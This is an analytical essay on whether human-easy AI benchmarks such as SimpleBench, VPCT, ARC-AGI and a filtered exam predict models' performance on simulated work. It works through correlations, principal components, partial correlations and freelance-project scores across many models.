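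An accountant who knows a tax rule but fails to apply it files the same wrong return as one who never learned it. But the cause of a model's error affects which other errors to expect. A model that lacks an ability should fail all tasks that need it, whereas a model that has the ability but is hindered by some condition should fail wherever that condition recurs, perhaps on tasks that look nothing like the test. The second kind of failure can therefore be more or less worrying than the first, depending on how common the condition is.

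### Gaps between the things a model knows

A filtered test can make a model look worse than it is in use, but the economist Joshua Gans argues that ordinary benchmarks make models look better. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), he derives this from a mathematical model, not from data on deployed systems.

Gans imagines all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. At scattered places on the line, which he calls knowledge points, the AI knows the right answer. Between two neighbouring points it must estimate from the known answers on either side. The right answer drifts at random along the line, so the estimate is least reliable in the middle of a gap. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

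d(X − d) / X

This is zero at either end of the gap, X/4 in the middle, and X/6 on average. Tasks in longer gaps therefore have larger errors on average.

A user is also more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, simply because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose pylons are the knowledge points and whose planks sag more on longer spans. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But somebody walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

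0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

In general, the walker's average is the engineer's average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. On this bridge CV is 3/5, so the walker's average is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8, as before. If the pylons stood at random places, CV would be 1 and the walker's average would be double the engineer's.

A benchmark that tests every region of the line equally, however wide, is like the engineer's average. A company might buy a model because of its good average score, and its staff might then find it less reliable than the score suggested. A better model may not remove this discrepancy. If the bridge had twice as many pylons, the spans would shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the whole bridge would be safer, but the longer spans would still make up 80% of the walk.

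### What the bridge assumes

The 6.8-metre figure depends on the walker covering the whole bridge evenly. Gans similarly assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, and most of the result depends on this assumption. It may well be false, because developers train models on what people write and improve them on what customers ask for, so knowledge points could be densest where users spend their time. If the walker spent 80% of the time on the short spans, the average would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's 5 metres would be too high.

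The result also depends on how the benchmark samples tasks. Gans notes that Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers to their own prompts, is closer to ordinary use than a fixed set of questions. A test filtered for known failures has the opposite bias from the engineer's average, because its makers look for the long spans.

Gans also assumes that unreliable tasks lie next to one another, in the middle of wide gaps. If so, close variants of a failed prompt should often fail too, but on Humanity's First Exam they usually didn't, so the failures look isolated. Gans could reply that prompts that seem close to people may be far apart for a model. But then users would have no way to tell where the gaps are until the model failed.

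Other assumptions matter less. Placing the knowledge points at random makes the penalty exactly double, but any uneven spacing produces some penalty. Gans also shows that users would still land disproportionately in large empty regions if tasks varied in many dimensions instead of along a line.

### Do filtered tests find the gaps that users meet?

Tests built from known failures probably find some of the errors that occur in ordinary use. The skills tested in Humanity's First Exam come from blunders that people had posted online, though some of those people may have been trying to make a model fail. But the exam only includes failures that look absurd, so it leaves out plausible mistakes, which people at work are more likely to miss.

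*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) also warns that filtering can remove questions about skills that a task requires but the filtering model already handles well, leaving questions that cluster around a few weaknesses. Such a test can show that a weakness exists, but not how serious it is or how many users encounter it.

Gans recommends reporting tests of rare failures separately from average scores. One example is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For combining a test of rare cases with an ordinary benchmark, Gans gives a weighted average:

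combined score = (1 − π) × ordinary score + π × rare-case score

Here π is the share of real queries that are rare cases, like the 1% in the invented example. Gans suggests usage logs as one source of weights for matching a benchmark to real use, but gives no figure for π.

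## Do models that score well on human-easy tests also score well on tests of work?

A test that can't give an everyday error rate may still rank models correctly. A correct ranking is enough for claim (a), which says only that models that fail more human-easy tasks are worse at work. Several groups publish tables of models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, some easy for people and some designed to resemble jobs. Models that do well on one kind mostly do well on the other. But newer models do better at nearly everything, so this agreement is less useful to a buyer than it seems. Even the most job-like benchmarks in these tables only simulate work, and none of them records errors in real deployment.

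### The easy tests in the tables

Three tests in these tables have a reputation for being easy for people. One is SimpleBench, which asks trick questions in text. Another is the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), which tests perception with 100 pictures of a ball and some ramps. For each picture, the model must predict which of three buckets the ball will land in. Epoch AI's *VPCT* page reports that three volunteers each got all 100 right. Random guessing would score about 33%. Some models were tested only once, and with 100 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score anything from 72% to 88%. VPCT can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it can't reliably rank models with similar accuracy.

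ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is less clearly easy for people. Its leaderboard gives people 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the test makers' technical paper implies a typical person would score about 53%. If a typical person fails nearly half the puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 is not really a human-easy test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 85%.

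### Most benchmarks rank models alike

Epoch AI computed rank correlations between pairs of 17 benchmarks, including only pairs with at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so even mathematics and coding tests tend to rank models similarly. Kearns describes two earlier analyses of older models that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73, so Epoch's figure is not unusual.

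Epoch relied on scores from many sources, whereas Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on benchmarks meant to measure different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as scores on benchmarks meant to measure the same one. In some cases, scores agreed more closely between benchmarks with the same format than between benchmarks with the same subject. This matters for claim (a) because SimpleBench is multiple-choice and most work tests require a finished product, so a low correlation between them might come partly from the difference in format. Desai and colleagues used only benchmarks whose items each consist of a single question and answer, so their results don't cover agents.

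Epoch's medians cover all pairs of benchmarks, but claim (a) concerns only pairs with one human-easy test and one work test. Some pairs may also have as few as five models in common. With five models, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more occurs by chance about one time in nine.

This broad agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on a single capability C:

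expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. When a model's capability C equals D, its expected score is 50%. The method estimates all these numbers together, and it can put the benchmarks on one scale because some models have been tested on several of them. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

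On this scale, a test counts as hard if most models fail it, even if any adult would find it trivial, and doing well on it raises a model's index. Across the benchmarks in Epoch's correlation analysis, the median rank correlation with the index was 0.90, and the range was 0.46 to 0.96. The correlations are high partly because each of these benchmarks is used to calculate the index. At least one benchmark, with a correlation of 0.46, ranks models quite differently from the rest.

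### How release dates inflate the agreement

Suppose eight models take an easy test and a work test. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Released | Easy test | Work test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | spring 2024 | 20% | 8% |
| B | spring 2024 | 25% | 14% |
| C | spring 2024 | 30% | 5% |
| D | spring 2024 | 35% | 11% |
| E | spring 2026 | 75% | 50% |
| F | spring 2026 | 80% | 60% |
| G | spring 2026 | 85% | 45% |
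| H | spring 2026 | 90% | 55% |

Over all eight models, the squared differences in rank add up to 20, so the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × 20 / (8 × 63) = 0.76

That is slightly higher than Epoch's median. Among the four models of spring 2026, the squared differences add up to 10, and the correlation is

1 − 6 × 10 / (4 × 15) = 0

The correlation is also zero among the four 2024 models. Somebody choosing a model in spring 2026 would learn nothing useful from the easy test, since F is the best at work but only third of the four on the easy test. The whole correlation of 0.76 arises because the 2026 models beat the 2024 models on both tests, which the buyer already knew. Release date explains this correlation, just as age explains the one between children's shoe sizes and reading.

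Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. Its METR Time Horizons benchmark measures the length of task an agent can complete, in human working time. The benchmark has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other tests.

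A model's release date alone predicts its capability well. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu built a capability measure from many benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. Zhu adds that almost any competent measure would correlate with release date.

But real scores don't behave like the extreme case in the table. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line to 19 models' scores over time on each of five benchmarks, then correlated how far the models scored above or below the line on different benchmarks. A model above the line on two benchmarks did better on both than its release date would suggest. This adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, so release dates accounted for some of the agreement between benchmarks, but not most of it.

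Krakauer also compared models within shorter periods, using four of the benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four later ones. Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise, which would make a score on one test a weaker predictor of scores on others than it used to be, but four models are too few to establish that. The five benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, general knowledge, science and short coding problems, and none of them is a human-easy test or a simulation of a job.

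### One main dimension

Dozens of benchmarks form hundreds of pairs, so researchers often summarise their scores with principal component analysis. If we plotted the eight models in the invented example with easy-test scores on the horizontal axis and work scores on the vertical axis, the dots would form a long, thin cloud from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores. The second is the longest direction at right angles to the first.

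With two tests on a standardised scale, and a correlation r of zero or more between their scores, the first component holds this share of the variance:

(1 + r) / 2

For the eight invented models, the ordinary correlation r, calculated from scores rather than ranks, is 0.96, so the first component's share of the variance is 98%. For the four models from 2026, r is zero and the share is 50%, the smallest possible with two tests. Release dates therefore affect components as well as correlations.

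Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explains about half of the variance, and its listed weights are all positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks. SimpleBench has a weight of 0.27, close to those of Aider polyglot, a coding test (0.29), and a set of competition math problems (0.28). Its weight is a little above that of SWE-bench Verified (0.23), in which models fix problems in real open-source software.

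This is the best support for claim (a) in the public tables for trick questions. Models that do well on coding and mathematics tests also seem to do well on SimpleBench. The support is weaker for perceptual probes. VPCT isn't among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights (0.19 or higher), so it appears to follow the main dimension less closely.

The analysis probably makes the main dimension look stronger than it is, because Epoch did not adjust for release dates. Epoch also filled in missing scores from the five most similar cases, which would tend to make models look more regular than they are.

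Other analyses suggest that a main dimension would survive an adjustment for dates. Removing the time trend from Krakauer's five benchmarks lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. Zhu used factor analysis, a related method that considers only the variance benchmarks have in common. The largest of the three factors accounted for 74.5% of that common variance, or 59.6% after an adjustment for release date, but the margin of error on the drop includes zero. Four of the twelve benchmarks simulate work, such as carrying out banking procedures for a customer, but none is a human-easy test.

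### A weaker dimension that separates agents from vision

Epoch's second component is much smaller and only borderline significant, meaning random data of the same shape would produce one almost as large. These are the second component's largest weights.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | tasks on a computer desktop | 0.37 |
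| OSWorld | tasks on a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicts where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

Among models with the same general capability, those that score higher on this component do better on agentic tasks and worse on VPCT. This seems at first to contradict claim (a) for perceptual probes, because it implies that models better at VPCT's falling-ball problems would be worse at office work.

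The component probably reflects differences between companies more than differences in perception. When its author showed the weights to a colleague, the colleague recognised the pattern as Claude. The five models highest on the component were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. VPCT also has the same sign on the component as FrontierMath Tier 4, which is among the hardest mathematics tests, so the component doesn't separate tasks people find easy from tasks they find hard. The desktop tests also involve vision, because the model has to see the screen.

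### Why would one dimension dominate?

Epoch offers two explanations for why scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of those abilities at once.

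The two worlds produce nearly the same score tables, but claim (a) is much more robust in the deep one. In the deep world, a model that does badly on SimpleBench has less of the ability that work also requires. In the contingent world, SimpleBench and work scores correlate only as long as developers improve both. A company could train its next model on thousands of riddles and raise its SimpleBench score without improving its work, or it could neglect riddles and still build a model that is excellent at programming.

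Training an AI system for one task sometimes improves its performance on others and sometimes doesn't. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early large language models, trained to predict the next word, overtook specialised programs at one language task after another. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence that improving one skill does not necessarily improve others, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests this, although such data might improve performance on other tasks too.

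Epoch suggests finding a benchmark unlike anything in the training data and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. This test is hard to carry out because outsiders don't know what the training data contain, and because benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention than others.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim. People can solve them, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, though both models are now out of date. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models mistaking an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Breakout, and then trying moves that made sense only in that game. That resembles the way models fail altered puzzles. But when strong models all score close to zero, the benchmark can't rank them,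 so their scores can't show whether it correlates with anything else.

### Four dimensions instead of one

A single capability scale cannot account for the scores of both people and models. Most people score almost perfectly on VPCT and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

A statistical model from August 2026 extends Epoch's approach to four abilities, or axes. The expected score of a test-taker on a benchmark is roughly

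g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

S is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's formula. The θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the a's are how much the benchmark draws on each, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-option exam. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

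ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT define an axis labelled "fluid intelligence". The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, help define a second axis, labelled "agentic capabilities". The other two axes cover scientific knowledge and older question-answering tests. Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one did.

Two abilities can be distinct and still rank models in a similar order, just as height and weight differ although taller people tend to be heavier. So the separate axes don't show that puzzles and perceptual probes are unrelated to work. Whether claim (a) holds depends on how closely the models' rankings on the two axes match. The separation may also come partly from the human test-takers, who are much better at VPCT than at science questions, whereas claim (a) concerns only differences between models.

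The four axes are also based on little data. Test-takers have scores on only about 6% of the possible benchmarks, or about six each. Many sets of axes fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis without extra assumptions produced two different sets. Getting a single set required assuming that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a family is likely to be better than the last.

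Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. The best models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence in the six runs, but not in the four. Positions on the agentic axis also differed between the two groups of runs for 18 small or old models, but were consistent for the leading models.

### Which benchmarks belong together?

Another 2026 analysis grouped benchmarks without assuming a set of abilities in advance. It started with 577 models and 50 benchmarks from Epoch's data and kept the 27 benchmarks with enough models in common. It then measured how many standard deviations each model scored above or below each benchmark's average. Two benchmarks counted as close if the models they shared had similar positions on both. Three clustering methods then sorted the benchmarks into groups, and four groups fitted best.

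One group of tests resembles economically useful work. It contains SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, APEX-Agents, a test of building websites, and GDPval, in which models produce the kind of documents that professionals are paid to produce. It also contains chess puzzles, perhaps because they too require thinking several steps ahead.

SimpleBench, both versions of ARC-AGI, and VPCT are in a different group. That group also includes two very hard academic tests (FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam) and several tests of long or demanding programming tasks, including METR Time Horizons. Sharing a group with those programming tests suggests that human-easy tests have something in common with work, but if they tracked work closely, one would expect them to be nearer to GDPval. The best guess offered in the exercise is that this group is the leftovers, recent benchmarks that older models find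 hard.

The exercise's distance measure makes this worse, because a model's position on a benchmark depends on which other models took it. The same model might be average on a benchmark that only recent models have taken and far above average on one with scores going back to 2023. Those two benchmarks would look far apart even if they ranked their shared models identically. An earlier version, which treated missing scores as average, grouped benchmarks mainly by when they came out, and the revised method may not have removed that effect completely. The three clustering methods also disagreed about some benchmarks, and many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common.

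### How good are the work columns?

Even a perfect correlation with a test of work is useful only to the extent that the test measures work well. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because models that saw its problems during training are more likely to solve them. It concluded that rising scores no longer reflect real improvement at software development. SWE-bench Verified is one of the coding tests in Epoch's first component and is also part of the economic-work cluster.

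A passing grade can also overstate how useful a model's work is, even if the model has never seen the problems. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of formatting problems, missing tests or poor general quality. Those agents date from early 2025, but the gap between passing automatic checks and producing usable work is still a reason to be cautious about any column that relies on such checks.

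Scores on a work test are hard to predict, even with questions written for that purpose. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), Wan and colleagues generated questions for particular occupations and compared models' scores on them with the same models' GDPval scores in those occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, these questions predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, but the study compared only ten models.

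A buyer may not need a special test. In Zhu's data, a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variance in its score on a work-like benchmark. Those eleven included the other work-like tests, so the figure would probably be lower for a buyer who had only academic scores.

The public tables therefore support claim (a) when the models are far apart. If one model fails many more trick questions than another, it is probably the weaker model and will probably do worse on simulated work, though a buyer might have guessed this from its release date. The support is weaker for perceptual probes, because VPCT follows the main dimension less closely and has the opposite sign from office tasks on the second. Buyers mostly choose between models released within months of each other, and the tables don't settle claim (a) for those choices. Settling it would require scores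 for many models released around the same time on both a human-easy test and a work test, compared after controlling for general capability.

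## Do human-easy tests tell us anything that general capability does not?

Suppose a company already knows the general capability of two models, perhaps from their scores on Epoch's index. Testing them on trick questions would be worth its time only if models that fail more of these questions than expected from their scores also make more errors at work than expected.

### Taking general capability out of a correlation

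A partial correlation measures the relationship between easy-test scores and work scores that general capability does not explain. To calculate it, we predict each model's two scores from its general capability and subtract each prediction from the real score. The partial correlation is the correlation between the easy-test differences and the work differences.

The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it. Call the easy test E, the work test W and general capability G:

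partial r = (r_EW − r_EG × r_WG) / √((1 − r_EG²)(1 − r_WG²))

If general capability were all the two tests had in common, we would expect the correlation between them to be r_EG × r_WG. Only the excess over that product is evidence that they share something else.

Take an invented example in which the two tests correlate at 0.73, which looks impressive. The easy test correlates with general capability at 0.9 and the work test at 0.8, so general capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.72. The partial correlation is

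(0.73 − 0.72) / √(0.19 × 0.36) = 0.04

General capability alone explains 64% of the variance in the work scores (0.8²). Adding the easy test raises that to 64.05%, so a buyer who has the general capability index can skip the easy test.

The partial correlation is sensitive to the inputs, though. It would be 0.27 if the correlations with general capability were 0.85 and 0.75. A handful of models is too few to estimate correlations that precisely.

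### A weak control leaves too much in

The calculation also needs a good measure of general capability. Researchers often use model size, the number of adjustable values in the network, because it is easy to look up. Kearns controlled for size on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. But size explained only 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask, so the remaining correlation may still partly reflect differences in general capability that size doesn't capture.

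Zhu describes an earlier analysis of 591 models in which general capability correlated with size at only about 0.6. If the same correlation holds in the invented example, and size is related to the two tests only through capability, then size correlates with the tests at 0.54 and 0.48. Controlling for size instead of capability gives a partial correlation of 0.64 between the tests, so the easy test seems to add a great deal, when the true figure, controlling for capability, is 0.04.

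A score on a broad test is usually a better control. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a 2025 paper on whether models can handle data unlike their training examples, controls for how well each model does on familiar data. This removes a correlation that the paper calls trivial, since better models tend to do better on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) checks whether creativity tests predict creative achievement beyond what general capability predicts, using MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, to measure general capability. One of its measures of achievement, Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking, correlates with MMLU-Pro at 0.87. General capability therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variance in a ranking that appears to measure literary talent, and a creativity test adds information only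 if it predicts some of the remaining quarter.

A study can also control for too much. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses SimpleBench scores, so controlling for the index when studying SimpleBench removes a little of what the study is trying to measure. This is probably a smaller problem than a weak control, because the index includes 41 benchmarks.

### Common sense as a predictor

Gevers and Daelemans made the most direct attempt to separate performance on easy questions from general capability. They tested 23 open-weight models from six families on four commonsense benchmarks. WinoGrande covers what ambiguous words refer to, HellaSwag covers how everyday scenes continue, Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of ordinary objects. People can answer the questions without special training, so these are human-easy tests, although the questions aren't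 designed as trick questions.

The models also took a reworked version of each benchmark, which either leaves out faulty questions or paraphrases the originals. Three more tests served as controls: a grammar test, a test of university-level mathematics and logic, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The outcomes were eight tasks that depend on things people leave unsaid. The last column of the table shows whether commonsense scores helped predict how an unfamiliar family of models would do.

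| Task | What the model must work out | Questions | Did commonsense scores help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | what a character with outdated information believes | about 192 | yes |
| TRIP | whether a series of physical events is plausible | about 100 | yes |
| Presupposition | what a sentence takes for granted | about 201 | somewhat |
| Implicature | what a sentence suggests without stating | about 121 | on one of two scoring methods |
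| Indirect Requests | whether a remark is really a request | about 64 | on one of two scoring methods |
| TimeDial | which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | yes, on the only scoring method used |
| CEI | what a speaker feels | 31 | no |
| SARC7 | what kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 | no |

Even before any controls, the commonsense benchmarks were mediocre predictors. Each benchmark's average rank correlation with the eight tasks was between 0.25 and 0.38. Individual correlations varied widely, from 0.88 between WinoGrande and False Beliefs to negative correlations with Implicature.

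A typical model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places out of 23. If the two rankings were unrelated, the average difference would be 7.7 places. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had about one model in common, and often none, so the benchmarks are not much help for picking the best model for a task.

Gevers and Daelemans then calculated partial correlations, controlling for model size, model family and the three control tests. None was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. This is weak evidence against the commonsense benchmarks, because with 23 models and so many controls, a partial correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to pass an ordinary significance test, and more after the correction. Some of the estimates were large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP, so the analysis could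 easily have missed a real link.

#### Predicting an unfamiliar family

The commonsense benchmarks did better under a second method. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five of the six families of models and used it to predict the sixth family's scores, leaving out each family in turn. One formula used only model size and the control tests, and others added commonsense scores. They measured the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average score, and negative for predictions worse than that.

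Adding commonsense scores raised R² for accuracy on False Beliefs from −0.28 to 0.48, and for TRIP from 0.04 to 0.45. For Presupposition, R² reached only 0.24.

These gains are large, but the baselines are suspect, because a formula that predicts worse than the plain average has hardly captured general capability. GPQA Diamond is probably so hard for the smaller models that they can only guess. Size is misleading across generations, since OPT-66B, from 2022, is almost as large as Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, but far weaker. HellaSwag and the other tests may have improved the predictions because they measured general capability in small models better than the controls did. If so, they added nothing specific to common sense, and the partial correlations, which also controlled for model family, are the better guide.

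The correlations also give reason to doubt that the benchmarks measure separate skills. Overall, benchmarks correlated slightly less with tasks from their own area than with tasks from other areas. If Social IQA measured social understanding, for example, it should predict performance on social tasks better than on physical ones.

#### Better questions did not predict better

Gevers and Daelemans found that fixing faulty benchmark questions, which research on benchmarks often recommends, did not make the tests more informative about performance elsewhere. Three of the four reworked benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had.

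The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, which predicted worse. Its rank correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Perhaps the wording of WinoGrande and False Beliefs contains similar regularities that stronger models exploit. This shared flaw could make one test a good predictor of the other, but it would not help predict performance on work that lacks the flaw.

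#### How far the result reaches

The 23 models in this study date from 2022 to 2024 and have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Nine had no training in following instructions. Gevers and Daelemans scored each multiple-choice option by the probability the model gave it, so no model wrote out an answer. This allows a fair comparison between tests, but it leaves out the written reasoning that made GPT-6.2 Astra and other current models much more consistent on easy text questions.

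The outcomes being predicted are also tests, and some are very small. With 31 questions, CEI could hardly rank 23 models accurately, so no benchmark could have predicted its ranking well. Nobody seems to have published the same kind of analysis with coding or agents' work as the outcome. More generally, a review that Zhu cites found that only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence that they measure what they are supposed to.

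### A case where a test did add something

Controlling for general capability doesn't always eliminate a test's value. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) used 29 models to study whether translated benchmarks predict scores on tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. It controlled for model size and scores on Belebele, a multilingual reading test.

The translated benchmark explained a further 14% of the variance in scores on one group of questions from Skolprov, a Swedish test. It explained a further 3% to 10% on the same type of question in Lithuanian, Estonian and Norwegian tests. It did not reliably explain any further variance on SwedishFacts, a second Swedish test.

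A study of about thirty models can therefore detect incremental validity if it is large enough. In this case the predictor and the outcome were both tests in the same language, so they might share skill in that language as well as general capability. The boat question seems to have less in common with a set of company accounts, though a picture-counting test might have more in common with a stocktaking job.

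### Easy questions and freelance projects

For current models, the nearest thing to a direct comparison is to set published family pass^4 scores on Humanity's First Exam beside published scores on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and reports how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as the professional's. It is a realistic simulation rather than live work, because the clients had already received what they paid for.

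Six models have both scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the freelance scores for four of them, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores for the other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model | Family pass^4 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 21.3% |
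| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.9% | 8.3% |

The model that scored highest on the easy questions completed about half as many projects as the model that scored second highest. Opus 5.5 did as well as GPT-6 Astra on freelance work, although it scored 20 points lower on the easy test.

Across all six models, the rank correlation is 0.66. Two random rankings of six models would agree at least that well about one time in eleven. Among the four newer models, the correlation is 0.4, and random rankings would agree at least that well more than a third of the time.

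These figures are sensitive to very small changes. The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has 240 projects, so the half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project. If GPT-6 Astra had completed two more projects, the correlation over the six models would be 0.77. Ranking the models by pass@1 instead of family pass^4 would also give 0.77, because Fable 5.1 would move ahead of GPT-5.5. Both changes together would give 0.89. Scale Labs' RLI leaderboard publishes no margin of error, but for a score near 21% on 240 projects it would be about ±5 points.

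The test conditions weren't equal either. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 helped filter the questions in Humanity's First Exam, which may have lowered their scores there. Anthropic reports Fable 5.2's freelance score at high effort and the others' at the highest effort available. In the Center for AI Safety's own tests, most models had a budget of $50 per project, but the more expensive Fable 5 had $150.

#### Within a company and between companies

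Anthropic's four models rank in the same order on both tests, and so do OpenAI's two, a pattern that the overall correlation hides. The rankings differ only between models from different companies. OpenAI's models do better on easy questions than their freelance scores would suggest.

This fits the small second dimension in Epoch's data, which separated Anthropic's models from OpenAI's partly by their relative strengths in agentic work and vision. Because most of Humanity's First Exam consists of pictures, it could badly mislead a customer comparing an Anthropic model with an OpenAI one. It might correctly rank two Anthropic models, but a measure of general capability would probably rank them the same way.

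A second test that is easy for people shows the same kind of reversal. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Fable 5 on the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (10.6% vs. 3.5%), but worse on freelance projects (6.3% vs. 15.8%). The visual gap is six questions out of 85, so it is weak evidence.

#### Two models with nearly equal capability

One can also control for general capability without a formula, by comparing models that are about equally capable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the easy test, GPT-6 Astra scores 83.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 49.7%.

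A gap of 34 points between such similar models means Humanity's First Exam measures something the index mostly misses. But the difference barely shows up in the freelance work, where GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8% of projects and Fable 5.1 completed 17.9%, or about seven fewer projects. The order reverses on Epoch's separate software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra scores 164.

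One explanation is that the freelance agents had help that isn't allowed in the exam. The Center for AI Safety gives each agent a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. An agent can zoom in on a picture or count with code, and the critic may catch mistakes. Another possibility is that errors on easy tasks make both models fail some projects, but other weaknesses make them fail many more.

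#### Other tests of work

Anthropic's page also lists scores on other simulations of work for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The table gives each simulation's rank correlation with family pass^4 across those five models.

| Test | Kind of work | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research | 0.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | coding | 0.5 |
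| AutomationBench | business workflows | 0.4 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | coding | 0.2 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | knowledge work | −0.2 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | using a computer | −0.6 |

The first row could support the claim that easy tests predict work, and the last could support the opposite. Even the two coding tests give conflicting results. Switching to AA-Briefcase's second score, an Elo rating, changes its correlation from −0.2 to −0.7. Five models are too few for any of these correlations to be reliable, and Anthropic chose which tests to show.

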